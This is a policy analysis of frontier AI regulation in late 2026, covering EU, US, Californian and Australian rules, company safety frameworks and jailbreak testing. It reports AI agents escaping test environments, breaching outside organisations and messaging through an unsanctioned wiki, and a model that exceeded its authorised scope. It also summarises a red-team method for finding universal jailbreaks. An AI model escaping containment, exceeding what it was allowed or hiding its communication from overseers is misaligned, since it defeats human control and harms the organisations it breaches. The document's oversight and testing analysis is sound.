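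According to Virkkunen's later account in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation. An operator could use that guidance to plan its next evaluation even if it received no request.

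The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but operators shouldn't treat them as optional. The Mondaq briefing explains that a company can ignore a simple request about certain AI systems without penalty, but ignoring one about a general-purpose model, or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, can lead to a fine of up to the Act's maximum. According to Euractiv, though, the Commission repeats an unanswered request before it fines anyone. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to specify its legal basis, its purpose and the information required, so an operator can check what it has to supply.

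The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. An employee or customer could use these to contradict an operator's answer, which makes a misleading answer riskier to give.

### From questions to threats of recall

KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) traces the Commission's steps up to mid-September, and later reports cover the autumn.

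| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
| 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
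| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases |
| By 9 October | Virkkunen confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions |

A recall is the strongest measure in the Act. Before ordering one, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the operator can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. An operator with a weakness to fix would benefit from bringing a plan with deadlines, because otherwise the Commission may impose its own.

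The spokesman wouldn't say when OpenAI's report about the wiki had arrived. According to KIberblick, which cites The Next Web, OpenAI's leadership had known about the activity for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Act requires operators to report serious incidents "without undue delay". If this incident qualifies as serious, the arrival date would show whether OpenAI met that duty.

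The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). It could use them to check an operator's claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It would still need access to the operator's systems to learn whether an intruder could copy the weights.

All the companies answered the August requests, and the Commission was analysing their replies when Virkkunen spoke to Portuguese journalists in November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but she said the reports didn't give the Commission a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission's further questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models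 were involved and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The two sets of questions came 74 days apart, which is quick for financial enforcement but slow for an industry in which an operator can train and release a new model in that time. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

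Uuk reports that three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the Commission's requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify the training compute and test results that operators report. An operator's own compute estimate helps determine whether it has systemic-risk duties, so an error could leave the AI Office unaware of a model.

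### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the dispute on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) details both positions.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers these incidents because nobody had placed the models on the EU market. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test environment as putting an agent into service. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects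 the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of the text is simpler, since a model can affect a market without being sold in it. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because an escaped agent can harm Europeans whether or not its operator meant to release it. If agents from an unreleased model broke into a hospital in Poland, the Commission could act under its own reading but not under Scannell's. If they broke into an American company with no European customers, the Commission probably couldn't act under either reading.

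Even if the Commission wins this argument, it could act only after an escape had affected Europe, and it would gain no general right to inspect purely internal tests beforehand. It may have a stronger claim when an operator tests a new version of a model already on sale in the EU, because its guidelines treat later training by the same operator as part of the same model's lifecycle. An operator that relies on the testing exemption should therefore check whether the model it is testing counts as new.

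### California's first year

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The public can read large developers' frameworks and transparency reports, but not their incident reports or their summaries of the risks from using models internally. The state's first summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, so there is no official public count of incidents for the first year.

That count may leave out some of the best-known incidents of 2026. An escape that injures nobody generally has to be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify because the agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, but an escape in which an agent simply used an open internet connection probably wouldn't. A low number in the 2027 summary would therefore be weak evidence that Californian operators had contained their models.

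The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer breaks its own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. ECO reported that Virkkunen told reporters several US states were investigating AI companies, but the report doesn't name the states or the laws involved, so it isn't evidence that California has enforced SB 53.

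Other bodies have used older laws against operators. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. An operator that complies fully with SB 53 can still face actions like these, because the law doesn't exempt it from rules on hacking or unfair business practices.

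California's governor also acted outside the statute in response to the incidents. On 18 September he signed an executive order to advance independent oversight of AI and explore an AI "kill switch", according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The order suggests he didn't think published frameworks and confidential reports were enough.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

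The quickest government intervention of 2026 appears to have used export law. According to Mills, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered access by foreign nationals employed by Anthropic in the US. Someone had reported a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

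Anthropic couldn't quickly restrict access for foreign nationals alone, so it disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June the department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

KIberblick also refers to a US block on the two models in June, which supports the claim that the block happened but not the details. Neither outlet is an official source or a major news organisation, so the exact dates and terms are provisional.

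If Mills is right, the department restricted the models and lifted the restrictions within 18 days, far faster than an AI-specific regulator has acted. The letter came ten days after a presidential order on AI security that ruled out mandatory pre-release licensing. An operator could therefore have followed every AI rule in force and still suddenly lost the right to serve foreign customers.

This approach was faster but less predictable. An operator can prepare more easily for a published threshold than for a letter prompted by a newly discovered jailbreak. It can at least keep a current record of which employees and customers are foreign nationals, and build a way to suspend access for particular groups. These measures might have spared Anthropic's American customers the shutdown.

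### Operators applying their own standards

OpenAI restricted its own work in August 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its strengthened security controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

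OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt once a model reached the Critical level. In August the company acted on suspicion alone, which is how a precautionary standard should work. But the halt covered only work that fell short of the new controls, and OpenAI itself decided when those controls were good enough. The first release came only 27 days after the warning. No company can build a shielded facility or vet a large workforce in that time, so any such measures must either have been under way already or not have been part of the response.

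In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is better evidence that tests affect decisions than any statement in a framework, because the company accepted a commercial cost.

Anthropic loosened its written commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version was a complete rewrite built around plans for future safety work and regular risk reports. It dropped the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, which the company could do because the pledge was voluntary. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it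 lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Six months later, in August, Anthropic paused some work anyway after its models had breached outside organisations. It halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A written policy is therefore an imperfect guide to what a company will do. But this pause came after the harm, and the old pledge was meant to stop work before harm occurred.

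### How researchers have graded company frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The "peer ceiling" is the overall score a company would get if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80% on the first of two equally weighted criteria and 0% on the second, and another did the reverse, each would average 40%, but the ceiling would be 80%. The ceiling for the twelve frameworks was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying what its competitors had already promised.

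| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning the protective measures | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Many also left themselves discretion over major decisions, including whether to pause development, by using phrases such as "may consider".

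These percentages depend on the grading criteria. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, also led the work proposing the framework behind the criteria, and companies that disagree with that framework will score badly whatever they do. The grading was also partly subjective, and it recorded whether a commitment was present without measuring its quality. The graders accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The relative results are more useful than the absolute ones because they show which measures at least one company has been able to promise. Anthropic's score predates the February rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't apply to the current version.

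An earlier comparison looks more favourable. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the third draft of the EU Code. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. They gave no scores and warned that the results don't indicate legal compliance.

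The two studies are compatible because they assess documents differently. A statement that a company "may use outside evaluators where appropriate" could count as a relevant quotation in the comparison but earn few marks in the grading. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that the draft Code's measures were unheard of in the industry, but weaker evidence that companies were ready to comply, because five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority.

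### Testing safeguards from outside

Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested products rather than reviewing documents. In the summer of 2026 they published a minimal standard for safeguards, which a model meets if users can't reliably get dangerous help from it with known or easily discovered jailbreaks. The standard covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks.

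The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional settings, false claims of authority and encoded text. They drew 1,000 combinations of these at random and had experts assemble another 500. They called a combination "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas. The results are from the week of 13 July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
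|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator that tests its safeguards only with random or automated attempts could seriously underestimate what a skilled attacker can do.

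A newer version of a model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced as many universal jailbreaks on the newer model, or more. An operator that reported only the biological result would give a misleading picture of progress.

A model may still have many universal jailbreaks even if the test found none. The building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If the 1,000 random ones tested were a fair sample, finding no universal jailbreak makes it 95% likely that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal, which could still mean up to 300,000. The testers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be more powerful. They say that passing doesn't make a model secure, but failing shows that it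 lacks defences other companies already use.

FAR.AI's standard is the most useful of the three studies for judging what operators do in practice, but it covers only misuse by customers. It doesn't measure whether someone could steal the weights or whether an agent could escape from a test.

### What a published framework does not prove

Anthropic's framework scored highest in the SaferAI study. Within five months, Anthropic's models began breaching outside organisations from test machines that were connected to the internet by mistake. Nobody could have discovered that connection by reading the framework. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, yet testers could find a universal jailbreak for one of the company's leading models for less than $300.

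A poor framework doesn't prove that a company manages risk poorly, either. The company may have a capable risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention, and the graders could score only what they could read. A regulator that relied only on published documents might press that company to write more and overlook another that has a well-written framework but does little to manage risk.

An inspector needs an operator's records to check whether the operator kept most of its commitments. Outsiders can test some safeguards without the operator's help, because anyone with a customer account can try to get past them. But they can't lawfully try to steal the weights or inspect a test network without permission. Public evidence on safeguards is therefore likely to improve faster than evidence on security and containment. Until independent testers get access to the security and containment measures,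 most of what outsiders know about them will come from operators' reports and from incidents.

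## Who should set the standard, and how binding it should be

A legislator who doesn't want to rely on operators' own reports must decide who writes the security standard and what happens to operators that ignore it. By December 2026, the options under discussion ranged from voluntary agreements with the White House to review by an intelligence agency before each major release.

### RAND's four models

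In their study of older security regimes, Mitch and colleagues also set out four ways to govern AI security.

**Government-enforced standards.** Congress would create a new institute within the Commerce Department. Operators of high-risk models would register, assess themselves and submit a security plan. The institute would assign operators to tiers, inspect them, run its own penetration tests and, if necessary, suspend their work. Operators would also have to protect against attacks by states, which the EU's Code doesn't expressly require.

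**Authorisation for federal use.** An operator would have to pass an outside audit before federal agencies could use its models, with stricter rules for more sensitive data. This requirement needs no new law, but it only affects companies that want government business. For example, an operator that earned $20 billion a year, including $400 million from federal agencies, would lose 2% of its revenue by refusing to take part. That might be less than it would spend on shielded buildings and staff vetting.

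Under industry certification, a consortium would write the standard, outside auditors would check compliance, and a public register would list the companies that passed. The consortium could withdraw a certificate and publicise the reason, but it couldn't fine anyone.

Under self-regulation with government help, companies would choose their own security measures. The government would share intelligence, help develop standards, and give companies access to its penetration testing and staff vetting programmes.

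| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements and come without cost figures. The "high" ratings for government standards also assume a regulator with enough specialists, which US health regulators, for example, have not had. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous the models are and whether market pressure is enough to make companies protect them, and they don't recommend one option over the others.

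### The voluntary American route

US federal policy in 2026 was closest to self-regulation with government help. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a framework under which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

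On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit.

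The advantage of this approach is speed. The White House got six companies to promise outside auditing without waiting for Congress, and the parties can revise the terms whenever the technology changes. But *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that it is unclear which agency should judge whether companies keep such commitments, or what would count as breaking them. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". A company could therefore face severe sanctions for refusing to make a commitment, even if breaking one carried no penalty.

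### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would create three tiers of developer, and each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
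|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework that meets federal minimum requirements, yearly independent audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

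The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the minimum requirements and license the verifiers. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August, and existing large developers would need a framework and an auditor by 1 March 2028.

The bill would close a gap in state incident-reporting laws by counting unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A theft of weights alone would therefore require a report to the federal government.

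Verifiers would judge whether the developer's safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient. The hypothetical model in the hospital example was ruled out under its operator's safety margin because it was expected to cause almost €9 million of damage a year. If users gained €1 billion a year from it, it would easily pass the bill's test. Verifiers would also have to count benefits that the developer is likely to estimate generously.

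The bill partly corrects verifiers' incentive to please their clients by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is when the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would exempt companies whose models were no longer among the most dangerous. But if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them.

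### Other American proposals

The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require the government to review covered AI models before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the review could be extended by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

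If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. If ten operators each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have an average of 3.3 reviews in progress at any time, or 6.6 if it always used the extension. Without enough staff for that, it would let some models through unexamined. A review before release also comes too late to prevent incidents during testing, like those of summer 2026.

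Anthropic has circulated its own bill privately among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly. The framework behind the draft applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on AI research and sold nothing would meet the financial threshold but have only the lightest duties under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending for its higher tiers.

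Senate leaders were working on another bill in September. It would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not yet published a text.

In its 21 October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require operators, hosting services, companies that build products on the models, and users to each secure the systems they control. It also wants public institutions to be better able to evaluate models before release. Sharing the duty makes sense because an operator can't protect a customer's passwords. But it would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which started inside OpenAI's own test environment.

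*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, would give the government the largest role in writing the standard. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a scale of hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. They would publish the scale within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid known risks would face penalties. Six months is very short for so many agencies to agree on a scale that covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to test it against real incidents.

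### Australia's planned standards

Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections. Under its planned AI Standards, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies with the most advanced models would have six duties if they wanted to operate in the country:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
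- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt to updated standards.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government hasn't specified which companies it means, what counts as "rapidly", what the penalties would be or when the duties would start.

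The announcement accompanied the results of a Rapid Review into the OpenAI agent that breached the Medicare statistics portal. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include considering compulsory reports, with deadlines, on models that misbehave and on cyber incidents involving agents. The review also recommended considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct and protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

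A parliamentary committee had separately recommended limits on how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it. These limits should lead companies to report more near misses, which outsiders seldom discover. They would be harder to justify for an incident that a company must report anyway, or one it concealed for 84 days.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

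The table places each proposal beside the RAND model it most resembles.

| Proposal | Closest RAND model | Power over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government standards, with private verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | In two House committees; Trahan is reworking it |
| American AI Security Act | Government standards | NSA review before release | In two House committees |
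| Anthropic's draft | Government standards, based on companies' own plans | Court order | Private draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government standards | Government block, with appeal to a court | No text published by mid-September |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government standards | Government evaluation before release | Company proposal |
| Hazard-level framework | Government standards | Safeguards required at each level | Policy paper |
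| Australia's AI Standards | Government standards | Undecided | Announced without draft legislation |
| June executive order | Self-regulation with government help | None; access is voluntary | Signed |
| September accord | Self-regulation with government help | None | Signed |

None of these proposals relies mainly on federal purchasing or industry-run certification. California's SB 813 comes closer to certification, with its approved private certifiers.

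LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to its two committees in July. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both House bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress will be more favourable to binding rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. But a bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass,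 and 11 senators and 31 representatives from outside the party to override a veto. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" might win that much support.

### Cost, small firms and open models

Critics fear that large companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a security company, replied that AI companies were losing business to cheaper Chinese models and wanted barriers they could define themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that a company already meets costs it little and may cost a new rival a great deal. The defence industry provides some evidence, since small contractors have avoided government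 work because of its security rules.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it covers only a handful of companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said tying coverage to development spending protects start-ups. If, hypothetically, an audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, a company that spends $1 billion on development over three years would pay about 1.5% of its development budget, while a start-up that spends $20 million a year would pay 25%. Tiered requirements therefore answer most of the objection about cost, provided legislators don't later extend the expensive duties to smaller companies.

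A small company that fine-tunes a very large open model might still count as a frontier developer, as it might under the state laws. It would then have to produce transparency and incident reports. Congress could prevent this by counting only the compute that the company itself used.

The case for open models is partly about competition. Anyone can download Chinese models, and no American law can stop that. If strict rules led American companies to stop publishing weights, researchers and small firms might switch to Chinese models and be no safer. An open-model developer could also argue that its model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available.

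The FRONTIER Act accepts that argument only in part. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can point to a textbook but probably not to a rival's chatbot. This would stop companies from using one another's releases to justify a steady increase in risk. It could also hold an American developer responsible for help that a free Chinese model already gives.

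The case for checks before release is stronger when a company publishes a model's weights, because a regulator can't recall downloaded copies. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. A legislator who wanted to protect open models could require an outside assessment only before a company publishes the weights of a model in the highest-risk tier.

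### Who writes the standard

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate on 16 September from 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The organisations want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and they want mandatory independent audits. The best evidence for their position is companies' record when left to choose, including SaferAI's low grades for company frameworks and the incidents of 2026.

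One argument for flexible standards is that the technology changes quickly. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The chemical security programme's cybersecurity guidance, which went more than ten years without an update, supports his view. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also rejects a licensing agency. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that AI's risks are too varied for one body to handle, and that the industry or its opponents could put political pressure on it. But he doesn't defend leaving companies alone, and he thinks private organisations can do much of the verification.

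These positions are closer than they sound, because government could set the required result, including which attackers an operator must be able to stop, and leave verifiers and companies to work out the measures. The FRONTIER Act permits this, but the Act's effect would depend on the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Requiring each framework to "address" weight security would change almost nothing, while requiring very large developers to withstand an OC4 attack, and prove it with a test, would be stricter than anything in the EU's Code.

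In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that impose little burden even if the worst risks never appear, and that don't put more careful companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few hands. These criteria suit a legislator who is unsure how serious the risk is. Compulsory reporting of stolen weights meets them easily, but a licence for every new model would be much harder to justify.

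### Whether the government can block a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident of certain kinds would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day.

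Anthropic's draft uses similar limits for harm but reverses the procedure. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. This protects companies better against a mistaken or political order. It is slower, although courts can issue emergency orders within a day or so. An official's order with immediate court review seems better when a model is already attacking other systems, because a few hours may matter. If a release is planned for next month, there is time to go to a judge first.

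Cato objects to blocking powers because a president could use them against a company whose model seemed politically biased. It also regards much of what people do with AI as protected speech. The fear of misuse has some basis, since the June export controls on Anthropic forced the company to disable two models worldwide. But the government imposed those controls without any AI-specific statute. A law that requires written reasons, an expiry date and court review could restrain the executive more than current law does.

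The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still restrict a model on another ground, such as export control, so Congress should specify whether they may.

Others want the government to have stronger authority, including the power to stop dangerous releases. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the power to stop releases in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

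Desai doubts that regulators could enforce a ban on models above a capability threshold, because capability measurements are still in development. This is a serious problem for automatic bans, but it matters less for an emergency order, which can rest on evidence about one model, such as a successful escape or a test in which it helped beginners build a weapon.

### Whether federal law displaces state law

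As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive federal reports and enforce the federal rules. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws.

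The sponsors want one clear national standard. It would save operators little work now, because the three state laws use nearly the same definitions and one document can satisfy most of them. It would save more if other states followed Illinois and added their own duties. More states probably will, since Democrats won six more governorships in November and many of their candidates had promised to act on technology.

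ARI and its allies want Congress to set a minimum and let states go beyond it. They fear that weaker federal laws will replace strong state ones. Some conservatives also oppose displacing state law. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" when the sponsors were circulating an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's reworked version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December. If federal rules allowed 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under Trahan's version but would lose it under the original. Courts would sometimes have to decide which law is stricter, for example if a state required faster reports but covered fewer incidents.

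Existing developers wouldn't need a federal framework or an auditor until a year after the FRONTIER Act became law. If state duties ended on the day the president signed the act, these developers could go for months without being required to have either. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.
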